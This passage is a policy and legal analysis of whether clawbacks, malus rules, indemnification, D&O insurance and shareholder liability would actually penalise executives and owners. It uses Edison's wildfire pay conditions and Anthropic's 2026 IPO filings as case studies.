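The condition probably changed pay plans. Safety and resilience made up 10 percent of Edison's target score in 2018, 45 percent in 2020 and 55 percent at the utility from 2022. Some of that increase came before the law, because the committee normally sets goals in February and had already raised the weight to 30 percent for 2019.

The evidence that California's wildfire fund law changed executives' behavior is much weaker. In 2024, Edison's equipment started 178 fires, up from 90 the year before, and five contractors died. Cash bonuses for four of its top five executives rose anyway, according to a Los Angeles Times article republished by TURN, a consumer group. TURN's director, Mark Toney, called the law's accountability measures "toothless".

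Edison has since insulated hundreds of miles of power lines, which should prevent fires. But it needs an approved wildfire prevention plan to get a certificate, and regulators let it charge customers for much of this work, so it might have done the same without any safety target in its bonuses.

The law also did not make the board stricter after a disaster. The company had eliminated executive awards for 2018, before the law existed, according to the pay plan it submitted to the state (Southern California Edison, 2021). Its response to the Eaton fire was milder. One company's decisions after different fires are not conclusive, but they suggest that boards already had the power to withhold awards and that the law did not make them use it.

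Energy Safety could press boards harder by rejecting weak executive pay plans. TURN has repeatedly asked regulators to reject Edison's plans, arguing that the company's pay committee has too much discretion in setting goals and in judging whether executives have met them. But if its plan is rejected, the company could lose its certificate, and with it the cap on repayments. With billions of dollars at risk, a regulator may hesitate to reject a plan over a few points in its scoring.

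Safety targets can also lead managers to hide accidents. In 2004, Edison admitted that some of its managers had concealed injuries, which helped the company win $35 million in performance bonuses from the state. It promised to return the money, according to EHS Today's *California Utility Admits Lying about Safety Data to Win Bonuses* (2004).

### Safety targets and recovery after a disaster

Safety targets reward executives for work that is frequent enough to measure, such as trimming trees or avoiding small fires. These targets can reduce the risk of a large fire if the precautions that prevent small fires also prevent large ones. But an executive can meet every target while leaving one dangerous power line in place. Recovering pay after a disaster would make that decision costly to the executive, even if no target covered the line.

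California's law requires safety targets but lets the company decide whether to deny bonuses after a deadly fire. It says only that a pay structure "may" deny them, and the state kept that wording when it extended the fund in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had proposed extending the fund from 2035 to 2045, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and lawmakers agreed to add another $18 billion.

Newsom had praised the pay condition in 2019, but by August 2026 he was criticising utilities for paying bonuses after fires (Baustin (2026), in *Newsom says wildfire liability ‘status quo doesn’t work,’ slams utility CEO bonuses*). He proposed that chief executives forfeit their bonuses for any year in which their company caused a fire with more than $1 billion of damage. Fortune reported that a later compromise bill would have barred executive bonuses if a company's equipment started a fire that damaged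 or destroyed more than 500 buildings.

The Eaton fire was more than 20 times that size. A rule like this would have cost Pizarro the remaining $1.6 million of his 2025 cash bonus, whatever the committee thought of his performance. It could also have applied to his share awards, worth $9.7 million when he received them, depending on how the law defined a bonus.

The deal collapsed at the end of the legislative session. According to *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’* (DiGangi, 2026), Pizarro was still urging the state to act in late October, when Edison and its parent faced about 2,000 lawsuits over the Eaton fire. California's large power companies had lobbied for Newsom's plan even though it would have put their chief executives' bonuses at risk, because it would also have shifted some of the cost of fires to insurers. Companies may therefore accept a real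 penalty for their executives if the government offers enough in return.

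## Whether insurance and indemnification cancel personal penalties

A penalty deters an executive only if she expects to pay it herself. When people sue the executives of a large American company, the company usually pays. It may indemnify them, that is, cover their legal costs, settlements or damages from its own funds. It usually also buys directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against them personally.

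### Who pays under Delaware law

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs them. Suppose the chief executive of a Delaware AI developer carelessly but honestly approves the release of a dangerous model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. Injured patients sue her, and shareholders sue her over the resulting collapse in the share price.

Her first protection is exculpation, a clause in the company's charter that excuses its leaders from paying damages for carelessness. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter excuse both directors and officers, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowingly breaking the law or taking an improper personal benefit. Officers also remain liable when the company sues them, or when shareholders sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, where any damages go to the company.

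Exculpation does not help her against the patients, because it covers only duties owed to the company and its shareholders. But if the patients win $50 million from her, section 145 of the Delaware Code lets the company pay all of it, provided she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them.

An executive does not fail the good-faith test through carelessness alone. In a 2005 case about Disney, a Delaware court described bad faith as self-dealing or "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". An executive who knew that her own safety staff thought a model was dangerous, and released it without looking into their warnings, might fail. But directors who have not been sued usually decide whether she passes, and they may have worked with her for years. The company can also leave the decision to independent lawyers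 or a shareholder vote. Neither a settlement nor a criminal conviction by itself creates a presumption of bad faith.

A company can pay an executive's lawyers while the case continues, as long as she promises to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify for indemnification. If she wins, it must cover her costs. Almost all public companies have turned the option to indemnify directors into a duty, by contract or in their bylaws. A company generally can't withdraw a right in its charter or bylaws after the conduct at issue, so even a new board that blames her for the disaster may have to pay.

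The rules are stricter for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. If an executive paid $50 million in damages and the company indemnified her, it would be returning her own money. The company can therefore cover only her legal costs, and if the court finds her liable, it must approve that payment.

Insurance fills this gap because Section 145 lets a company insure its directors and officers even against liabilities for which it could not indemnify them. The table shows the result for the careless but honest chief executive.

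| Who sues her | Can the charter excuse her? | Can the company pay the damages? | Can insurance pay them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured patients | No | Yes | Yes, unless the policy excludes injuries |
| Shareholders, for breach of her duty to them | Yes | Yes, if the charter does not excuse her | Yes |
| The company, or shareholders on its behalf | Not for what she did as an officer | No, only legal costs | Yes |

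Since February 2022, Delaware corporations have been able to buy directors and officers insurance from a captive, which is an insurer they own (Luneau and Micheletti, *Delaware General Corporation Law Amended To Authorize Use of Captive Insurance*, 2022). Ordinary cover had become scarce and expensive, especially for companies in new fields such as technology, according to Cooley's *Delaware Expands Use of Directors and Officers Captive Insurance* (2022).

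A captive insurer's money comes from its owner, so a company can now pay indirectly for damages it may not pay directly. Under Delaware's conditions, once a final judgment has established illegal profits, deliberate crimes or fraud, or knowing violations of law, the captive cannot cover them unless the company could indemnify the person anyway. An independent administrator, or the people who would decide on indemnification, must approve payments for current directors and officers. If the captive will help pay to settle a derivative suit, the company must disclose this to shareholders in the settlement notice.

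### What the insurance covers

Directors' and officers' policies usually have three parts. Side A pays directors and officers when the company does not indemnify them, for instance because it is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company when it indemnifies them. Side C covers the company's own liability, typically in lawsuits by investors. Claims against the company can use up a shared policy, so some companies buy separate Side A cover that only individuals can draw on.

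Policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, as well as profits a person had no legal right to. But many apply the fraud exclusion only after a final judgment, and nearly all investors' lawsuits settle before then. An executive who committed fraud can therefore often settle and have the insurer pay.

Most insurance leaves customers with part of the loss, so they still have a reason to avoid it, but directors' and officers' insurance generally does not. In a 2004 survey, 98 percent of companies had policies with no deductible for individuals.

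### How often directors pay from their own pockets

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched for cases in which outside directors, who do not help manage the company, had personally paid damages or legal costs. Court records rarely reveal who paid a settlement, so they also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers, brokers and officials. They found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005, although investors filed 3,239 federal securities lawsuits between 1991 and 2004 alone.

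Only one of the 13 cases had gone to trial. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for selling their company without informing themselves properly. The case settled for $23.5 million, but the company had only $10 million of insurance. The buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity.

The largest payments followed the bankruptcies of WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million between them, or about $2 million each, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million to investors. In both cases, the investor leading the lawsuit insisted that the directors pay personally, even though there was no evidence that they had knowingly taken part in the fraud.

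Black and colleagues think this can happen again only in a "perfect storm", which requires an insolvent company whose damages exceed both its remaining money and its insurance, investors with an unusually strong claim, and culprits rich enough to be worth pursuing. An AI catastrophe could easily meet the first condition, since it might bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. The victims would then have good reason to sue wealthy individuals.

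The study is weaker evidence about executives, who know more about the company's decisions and are easier to hold responsible. It left out a $4 million payment by the founder of Symbol Technologies, for example, because he had been chief executive during part of the alleged fraud. Regulators can also make executives pay, as they did at Wells Fargo.

*Liability Risk for Outside Directors* compared several countries and found that outside directors rarely pay personally in any of them, although the countries' laws differ greatly. According to a companion article by Black and colleagues, markets and politicians tend to restore directors' protection when something threatens it. Delaware allowed exculpation for directors in 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, and extended it to officers in 2022.

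### Whether insurers make executives more careful

Insurance need not weaken deterrence if the insurer charges careless companies more or refuses to cover them. An insurer that expects to pay for executives' mistakes has a financial reason to do this. But Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the industry and found that insurers did not monitor how companies were run.

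Insurers of factories often require sprinklers or safety training. According to Insurance Journal, directors' and officers' insurers required nothing similar and let companies choose their own lawyers and manage their own defence. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on a later book by Baker and Griffith, reports that the two also found that premiums did not vary with risk.

Baker and Griffith suggest that managers buy this insurance largely for their own benefit, with shareholders' money. If so, managers have little reason to choose an insurer that would interfere, and lawsuits then do less to align their interests with shareholders'.

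Verstein (2022) argues in *Changing Guards* that insurers tolerate even terrible management because they expect to keep the customer and recover their losses through later premiums. He proposes making companies change insurers regularly, so that insurers could not count on those later premiums. This might make insurers more selective, but a new insurer would know less about the company, which matters if the risk is as hard to judge as an AI model's safety.

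Interviews from the 2000s can't settle how insurers would treat AI developers today. In Snape's *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*, executives at the insurance broker Gallagher say that insurers considered sending companies an AI questionnaire but have mostly decided against it. The insurers' main worry is that companies will exaggerate what AI can do for them, which could mislead investors. An insurer that checks for exaggeration could still miss an unsafe model.

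### Rules that ban indemnification or insurance

Some rules prevent the company from paying an executive's penalty. In 2010, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that companies cannot indemnify executives for pay they must return under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. McGuireWoods' *2nd Circuit Rules that Companies May Not Indemnify Executives for SOX 304* (2010) interpreted this and related cases as covering even executives who did nothing wrong.

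Rule 10D-1, which requires companies to recover executives' bonuses after an accounting restatement, explicitly bans indemnification. The SEC reasoned in 2015 that a company has not really recovered a bonus if it has agreed to reduce the executive's loss. The law firm Allen Matkins objected that the SEC had overlooked state law, which gives companies wide power to indemnify. But the SEC has the better argument, because a company that gave the money back would undo the recovery.

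Mondaq's *Has the SEC Conflated Indemnification and Insurance?* points out that the rule's text does not mention insurance. The ban on company-bought insurance appears only in the SEC's explanation of the rule, which is quoted in The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' insurance. A listed company might argue in court that the explanation goes further than the rule, but it would risk a conflict with the SEC and its stock exchange to save its executives a fairly small premium.

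Lawyers have also asked whether the company can pay an executive's legal costs in a clawback dispute. In *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2023), Ali Nardali of the law firm K&L Gates interprets the ban as covering those costs too.

Israel Desks' *June Edition 2023* (2023) notes that an executive may be able to buy insurance to fund repayments under Rule 10D-1, though the company cannot pay or reimburse the premium. If one company in 70 each year has a restatement that reduces profit, and its chief executive would then owe $3 million, the expected loss is about $43,000 a year. The insurer would charge more, partly because the executives most eager to buy would be those who doubted their own accounts, but an executive with a $10 million bonus could easily afford the premium.

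Under Part 359 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), an American bank cannot indemnify its directors, officers or employees for the costs of a case in which a federal banking regulator fines them, removes them or bans them from the industry. The bank can buy insurance for their legal expenses, but that insurance cannot cover judgments or penalties. Part 359 does not apply to damages that executives owe to shareholders in a private lawsuit.

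A bank can also advance legal costs during the case. According to the text on LegalFix, the bank's board must first conclude in writing that the payment will not endanger the bank, and the employee must promise to repay any amount that turns out to be prohibited. Accused executives can therefore have a well-funded defence even though they must pay any fine themselves, as the three at Wells Fargo who fought the OCC did.

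British rules are the strictest about executives' own insurance and hedging. Senior bankers must promise not to insure their deferred bonuses or hedge them, for example with a derivative that pays out when the bank's share price falls. Rule 10D-1, by contrast, does not stop executives from buying their own insurance against clawbacks. A British bank may still struggle to discover a banker's private contract with an insurer. The promise covers only pay, so bankers can still benefit from ordinary insurance against lawsuits.

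### Higher salaries to make up for pay at risk

None of these bans stops a company from raising salaries. In a competitive job market, an executive who might lose her bonus will ask for more money or go to a company that doesn't put her bonus at risk. Economic theory suggests that whether a raise cancels the penalty depends on how the company pays the raise.

Suppose an executive has a bonus of $4 million at risk. If she is careless, there is a 5 percent chance that she will lose it, and if she is careful, the chance falls to 2 percent. Care is therefore worth 3 percent of $4 million to her, or $120,000. In general, if she loses a bonus B with probability p when careless and q when careful, and someone reimburses a fraction k of the loss, her gain from being careful is:

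(p − q) × (1 − k) × B

Her salary does not appear in this formula. Even if she is careful, she expects to lose 2 percent of $4 million, so the company could raise her salary by $80,000 to compensate her. She would receive the raise whether or not a disaster happened, so she would still have $120,000 to gain from care. The table compares this raise with other ways of protecting her.

| What happens | What care is worth to her |
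|---|---|
| Nobody compensates her | $120,000 |
| The company raises her salary by $80,000 | $120,000 |
| The company moves half of her bonus into salary | $60,000 |
| The company gives her a new $3 million award if she loses the bonus | $30,000 |
| She buys insurance that covers 90 percent of the loss | $12,000 |

The insurance figure assumes her premium doesn't depend on how careful she is, which is realistic if insurers don't monitor her. A large enough raise could also make the penalty slightly less of a deterrent, because a richer person may worry less about losing $4 million.

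The raise still costs shareholders money, and more than $80,000 if she dislikes risk, but it pays for an incentive that works. The greater danger is that the company will put less of her pay at risk or quietly replace what she loses. For example, the options that Edison's chief executive received soon after the Eaton fire gained far more on paper than he lost from his bonus. The company would have awarded some options anyway, so they didn't simply replace the lost bonus, but a generous award at a low share price can have the same effect as insurance.

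The evidence on pay is mixed. British banks quickly moved pay into salaries in response to the European bonus cap, but they might respond differently to a clawback, which puts bonuses at risk instead of limiting them. Deferring pay may have raised bankers' total pay, whereas American companies with stronger clawbacks paid their chief executives less.

A regulator could limit these responses by requiring a minimum share of pay to remain at risk and restricting new awards after a disaster. California's conditions for power companies include something like the minimum share, but no restriction on new awards after a disaster.

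### Insurers' AI exclusions

Executives could become more exposed if insurers stopped covering AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that in 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion that removes cover from directors' and officers' policies for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Developing AI is an AI company's whole business, so a policy with this exclusion would be nearly worthless to its executives. Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE among other insurers that have drafted restrictions on AI claims.

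The best-known exclusions of 2026 concern a different kind of insurance, general liability, which covers a company when it injures people or damages property. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use them.

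In July 2026, speakers at an event held by the insurance broker Willis said that explicit AI exclusions were still rare in directors' and officers' insurance policies, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). One likely reason is competition. Gallagher executives described a market with plenty of insurers looking for customers, though they expect AI exclusions eventually.

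Older exclusions might already block some claims. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh point out in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* that many directors' and officers' policies exclude bodily injury, property damage and failures in professional services. The bodily injury exclusion could apply to the hospital patients' lawsuit against the chief executive. Depending on the wording, an insurer might also refuse to pay when shareholders sue over the same disaster.

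An exclusion would not necessarily make executives pay personally. A solvent developer could still indemnify them against the patients' claims, and it could set up a captive insurer to cover derivative suits. Losing commercial insurance would matter most if the developer went bankrupt, because executives would then have no company to indemnify them. A captive might still have money, but only if the developer had funded it adequately beforehand. AI exclusions could therefore expose executives to more personal loss from the worst disasters while changing little for smaller ones.

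### Insuring shareholders

A company cannot indemnify shareholders who owe money under double or pro rata liability, because it has run out of money by the time they have to pay, so insurance is their only protection. There is no obvious legal objection to such insurance, because shareholders would owe the money whether or not they had done anything wrong, and insurers routinely cover no-fault liabilities.

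Insurance would weaken the deterrent less for shareholders than it does for executives. If insurers charged more to cover shares in dangerous developers, those developers would still find it harder to raise money, as supporters of shareholder liability intend. Victims might also benefit, because collecting from a few insurers is easier than collecting from thousands of shareholders. But if premiums were the same for every developer, reckless developers would face no extra cost.

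The larger problem is finding anyone to sell the insurance. In the earlier example of pro rata liability, the shareholders together owed $10 billion, which is about as much cover as the largest policies of any kind provide. Insurers who exclude AI from a company's own policy have little reason to accept the same risk from its shareholders. Large investors would probably rely on owning shares in many companies instead, which spreads the loss without cancelling it.

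### Which penalties survive

Cancelling pay that an executive has not yet received, known as malus, is the hardest penalty to undo. Ordinary directors' and officers' insurance covers claims made against an executive, but here she would be the one claiming the money. Most of what Wells Fargo's board took from its executives was pay of this kind. A company can still make up the executive's loss with new awards, so a malus rule should restrict those too.

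Executives also mostly bear the loss themselves when bonuses are recovered under Rule 10D-1 or American bank regulators fine them, because the company cannot pay on their behalf. They may still be able to buy their own insurance against recovery under Rule 10D-1. Requiring American executives to make the British promise not to buy such insurance would prevent this.

Executives rarely pay damages for carelessness themselves while the company is solvent, however large the award. They are supposed to pay damages for fraud themselves, but they can often avoid this by settling before a court reaches a verdict. Making AI executives easier to sue would therefore give victims another source of insurance money without necessarily costing the executives anything. To change that, lawmakers would have to require each executive to pay part of the damages personally, and prohibit the company and its insurers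 from reimbursing the executive.

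## Whom these rules would reach at Anthropic and other AI developers

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, control the company through a single share that carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds. A charge based on ownership would not apply to that share, and a clawback of executives' bonuses would leave nearly all of the founders' wealth untouched. Anthropic is a good test case because it had to publish its pay and ownership before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

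### Shares, votes and control

Anthropic (2026) set the offering price at $83 a share the evening before trading began. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed, and paid about $93.5 billion in total. Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares for roughly $280 million and kept about 239 million shares, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

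Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to dividends and sale proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Generally none | Same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | The Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | None |
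| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust exists to keep Anthropic to its public mission, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Each founder has one vote in the Founder LLC (Gerut 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave.

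Anthropic's founders own about 13 percent of the shares that carry economic rights. Amazon owns 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, nearly all of it in shares without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). More than 400 venture investors have put money into the company, but no venture firm owns more than 5 percent.

### What Anthropic pays its executives

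Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $18 million for 2025, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, received $16.4 million. Most of this pay came in shares and options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). Their salaries rose to $1.4 million each in July 2026.

Their share awards for 2026 are far larger. Anthropic gave each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares later. At $83 a share, each executive's units were worth about $244 million. The units vest, or become shares the executive owns, in quarterly instalments over several years as long as the executive stays at the company.

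Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, joined in 2024 and received an option to buy what are now 14 million shares at $1.299 each. On November 27, eight days after trading began, he used it to buy 830,000 shares for about $1.1 million and sold them for about $75 million, according to his SEC filing, Rao (2026), *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*.

### What Rule 10D-1 would recover

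As a Nasdaq company, Anthropic must have a policy for recovering executives' excess bonuses after a restatement, and it must cover the two Amodeis and Rao. Anthropic does not count the other five founders as executive officers, even though their titles include chief science officer, chief compute officer and chief architect. Under the rule, executive status depends on whether a person makes policy for the company, whatever their title, so the SEC could disagree with Anthropic about some of the five.

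Counting them would probably change little, because Rule 10D-1 reaches only pay that depends on a financial measure, and none of the awards Gerut describes does. The Amodeis' stock units vest if they stay in their jobs. A quarter of Rao's option vested on the same condition in April 2025, followed by one forty-eighth each month. An option gains value when the share price rises, but that does not make it incentive-based pay if the holder only has to remain in the job. Some of the Amodeis' units also depended on the stock market listing, but this condition should not bring them under the rule either, because listing a company is closer to completing a project than to hitting a profit target.

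The rule does not cover the founders' original shares, because they received them for starting the company rather than for meeting a target. It also does not cover anything an executive received before the listing, so even a bonus based on false revenue figures for 2025 would be exempt.

If Anthropic had to restate its 2028 revenue, executives could therefore keep every share that vested that year, or the proceeds if they had sold at an inflated price. Anthropic would have nothing to recover unless it had introduced awards tied to revenue, profit or the share price before then.

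The older clawback in section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could recover more if misconduct caused the restatement. It would apply to a $75 million sale by Rao in the 12 months after the false figures came out. Section 304 does not cover a president, so Daniela Amodei would keep her pay.

Neither law would recover pay over a dangerous release if the company's accounts were accurate. As a Delaware corporation, Anthropic could also generally indemnify honest executives whom victims sued. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty lets the directors put safety ahead of profit, but victims cannot sue to enforce it because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders.

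### What a British malus rule would add

Anthropic already defers most of its executives' pay. Rao's option takes four years to vest, which matches the deferral period at British banks. Under a malus rule, executives would risk losing the unvested part for a serious failure of risk management, as well as for leaving.

Rao's option vests in 48 monthly portions, 31 of which had vested by November 27. The other 17 covered about 5 million shares, worth roughly $440 million at $90 a share after the exercise cost, or about a third of the value of all the Anthropic shares and options he reported. Anthropic could not recover any of this under Rule 10D-1, but the board could cancel all of it under a malus rule. The amount the board could cancel falls by about $26 million a month as the option vests, and reaches zero in April 2028.

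The British definition of risk takers would also cover any of the other five founders who vote on releasing a model, along with less senior staff on the same committee. The rule would need to name time-vested shares, because a rule limited to "bonuses", as bankers use the word, could exclude most pay at Anthropic.

Malus would still be a small penalty for the founders. If either Amodei lost all of the 2026 stock units, the loss would be at most $244 million, a little over 1 percent of a stake worth about $20 billion. The rule would therefore put much more pressure on a well-paid employee than on the people who control the company, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

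The British seven-year clawback would also reach shares that had already vested, but not those the founders received for starting Anthropic. Lawmakers would also have trouble attaching conditions to awards that executives already hold, as the Swiss government found at Credit Suisse. A new law would mainly govern future awards, which the founders do not need. Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Reuters that founders can live off the equity they already own.

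A government would have to reach founders' existing shares to put their real wealth at risk. It could require founders to place, say, a tenth of their stake with an independent trustee and forfeit it after a defined safety failure. At Anthropic, a tenth would be about $2 billion each, eight times the value of the 2026 stock units. Courts might treat an outright order as a seizure of property. A government could more easily defend a condition that founders accept in exchange for its support, as California's power companies accepted limits on pay.

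Somebody would also have to enforce malus. Anthropic's board is in some ways better suited to this than Wells Fargo's was, because trustees with no financial stake choose most of its members. But Daniela Amodei chairs the board and Dario Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq also exempts controlled companies, in which a single holder has most of the votes, from having an independent pay committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the directors it chooses might punish fraud more readily than a reckless release.

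### Double liability at par, at cost and at market value

Double liability would matter only after Anthropic had run out of money. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised before the listing, of which $131 billion was still on hand. The share sale raised another $92 billion, and a group of chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same time. Anthropic could therefore now pay for a $200 billion disaster out of cash.

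That cushion may not last, because Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. As it spends the cash, less will be left for victims. If it went bankrupt, suppliers whose contracts it had broken would compete with victims for what remained.

Amazon and Google together held 28.4 percent of the shares, worth about $316 billion at $85 a share, which implies that there were about 13.1 billion shares after the offering. How much a second charge on those stakes would raise depends almost entirely on how lawmakers define the charge.

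Lawmakers who copied the old bank rule would charge shareholders the par value of their shares. Many technology companies set par at $0.0001 a share. If Anthropic's were the same, its shareholders would owe $1.3 million in total, slightly less than Dario Amodei's annual salary. A par value of one cent would raise only $131 million. Delaware also lets companies issue shares with no par value, so any company could reduce the charge to zero.

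The nearest modern equivalent of what bank shareholders owed is the money investors have paid into the company. The three sums above total about $259 billion. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because some of the earlier money came as loans that Amazon can convert into shares. Spread evenly, the charge would be about $20 a share.

Basing each share's liability on the price its first buyer paid would be much less fair. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year it bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Someone who bought in the public offering paid $83 and would owe at least 16 times as much per share as Amazon. The founders would owe little because they paid little for their shares. Otherwise identical shares would also carry different liabilities, so investors could not trade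 them at one price.

A charge at market value would raise the most. At $83 a share, a receiver could demand at most about $1.1 trillion, because only the 13.1 billion existing shares have owners to charge. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives Anthropic's value as about $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that this value is fully diluted, which means it counts about 18 billion shares, including those that people could acquire by exercising options or converting notes.

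The table shows what different holders would owe on each basis, assuming a par value of $0.0001.

| Holder | Par value | Average paid in, about $20 a share | Offering price, $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $190,000 | $38 billion | $160 billion |
| Google | $180,000 | $35 billion | $149 billion |
| Each founder | $24,000 | $4.7 billion | $20 billion |
| Investor with 100 shares | 1 cent | $2,000 | $8,300 |
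| Founder LLC, for the Class F share | Less than 1 cent | Nothing | Nothing |
| All shareholders | $1.3 million | $259 billion | $1.1 trillion |

A market-value charge needs a fixed valuation date, because the shares of a failed company are worth almost nothing. Moving that date by one day would have changed Anthropic's total charge by about $157 billion, since its shares closed at around $97 on their first day and fell to $85 the next afternoon. An average over several years would be steadier, but it would leave investors unsure what they owed while the price was rising quickly.

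If receivers collected about half, as they did from bank shareholders, a charge based on money paid in would raise $130 billion, about 1.3 percent of the $10 trillion of harm in Weil's example of a million deaths. The charge is large enough to worry investors, but it would not fully compensate victims of the worst disasters.

### Notes and options that owe nothing

Amazon still holds unconverted notes. Converting them all would raise its stake from 14.7 to 23.8 percent, which implies about 1.6 billion more shares. Under double liability at the offering price, this would add $130 billion to what Amazon could owe. Amazon could avoid that added liability by keeping the notes, which would still gain value if Anthropic did well.

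Hansmann and Kraakman's answer to this trick requires proof that a company used convertible notes to avoid liability. Amazon could reply that it bought its notes in 2023 and 2024, when no such liability existed. A workable law would have to count convertible notes as shares, whatever the reason for holding them.

Employees could do something similar by leaving their options unexercised until they were ready to sell. They would then need to hold shares only briefly. Rao, for example, bought and sold the 830,000 shares on the same day.

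### The founders' controlling share

The Class F share would carry no liability on any basis that depends on money, because it has no economic rights. The founders would still owe about 13 percent of the charge for their ordinary shares, while holding 50.1 percent of the votes. Amazon and Google would bear 28 percent with almost no votes.

The gap between the founders' control and their share of the charge could widen a lot. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, though Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. If they all keep it, their share of the charge would fall to under 3 percent and charities would owe the difference, while the founders' control would not change.

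Dario Amodei votes 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Giving shares away is admirable, and nothing suggests that the founders did it to avoid liability. But a charge based on economic ownership would fall on the charity, even though a founder casts the vote.

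Lawmakers could instead divide the charge by votes. The Founder LLC would then owe 50.1 percent of the $259 billion, or $130 billion. It may own nothing except the Class F share, so a receiver would have to pursue its members for about $18.5 billion each. The old bank cases only partly support this, because the holding company Banco Kentucky had to pay on the grounds that it had both the votes and the dividends, and the Class F share pays no dividends.

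LoPucki's controller liability applies to whoever actually controls a company, so a court would not need to value the share. At Anthropic, the court would have to choose among several candidates. No founder has a majority in the Founder LLC. The trust elects most of the board, and the chief executive runs the company but answers to the board. The court could hold all seven founders liable together, which would be harsh on any founder who had voted against a release.

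Holding the trust's members liable would be a mistake. They have no financial stake, and few sensible people would accept the role if they could lose their homes. A statute on controller liability could cover holders of a controlling share and exempt people who only choose directors for a public purpose.

### Which shareholders could pay

Amazon could probably pay $38 billion and Google $35 billion, but $160 billion for Amazon and $149 billion for Google would hurt even them. They could try to move the shares into subsidiaries with no other assets, but courts stopped bank shareholders from doing much the same. The companies that agreed to buy the $26 billion of non-voting shares also include Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and Micron. A receiver could find these companies and sue them in American courts. TSMC Partners, owned by a Taiwanese chipmaker, might be harder to pursue.

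A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic could also hurt these shareholders more than most. If it led governments to restrict AI, demand for chips and cloud computing would collapse just as the shareholders' liability came due. Bank shareholders had the same problem in the Depression.

The founders would pay the smallest share of what they owed. Their $20 billion stakes would be worthless after a failure. Unless they had sold more shares by then, each would have about $280 million from the offering, before tax, to pay a bill of $4.7 billion. The charge could take everything they had outside Anthropic, which is a strong threat to a founder, but it would collect only about 6% of the bill.

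Many employees would be in the same position on a smaller scale. Someone with 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offering price, would owe about $200,000 and would probably lose her job in the same week. She may have had no say in the release that caused the harm. A law could exempt employees below a certain rank, and victims would lose little, since most of those employees would have little left to pay with.

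Extended liability may be hard to collect from venture funds years later, because they usually pass shares or sale proceeds on to their own investors once a company has listed, and then wind up. Iconiq's stake was worth more than $26 billion after the offering, which implies a bill of about $6 billion. A receiver trying to collect it five years later might find the fund empty and have to pursue the pension funds and universities that had invested in it.

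Index funds would be among the most reliable payers because they own shares in hundreds of companies and could sell some to cover a charge. If Anthropic made up 1.5 percent of a fund's holdings at the offering price, a charge of $20 a share would cost the fund another 0.4 percent of its assets. But an index fund buys whatever is in the index, so it cannot punish a reckless developer by refusing to invest. It also could not outvote the founders.

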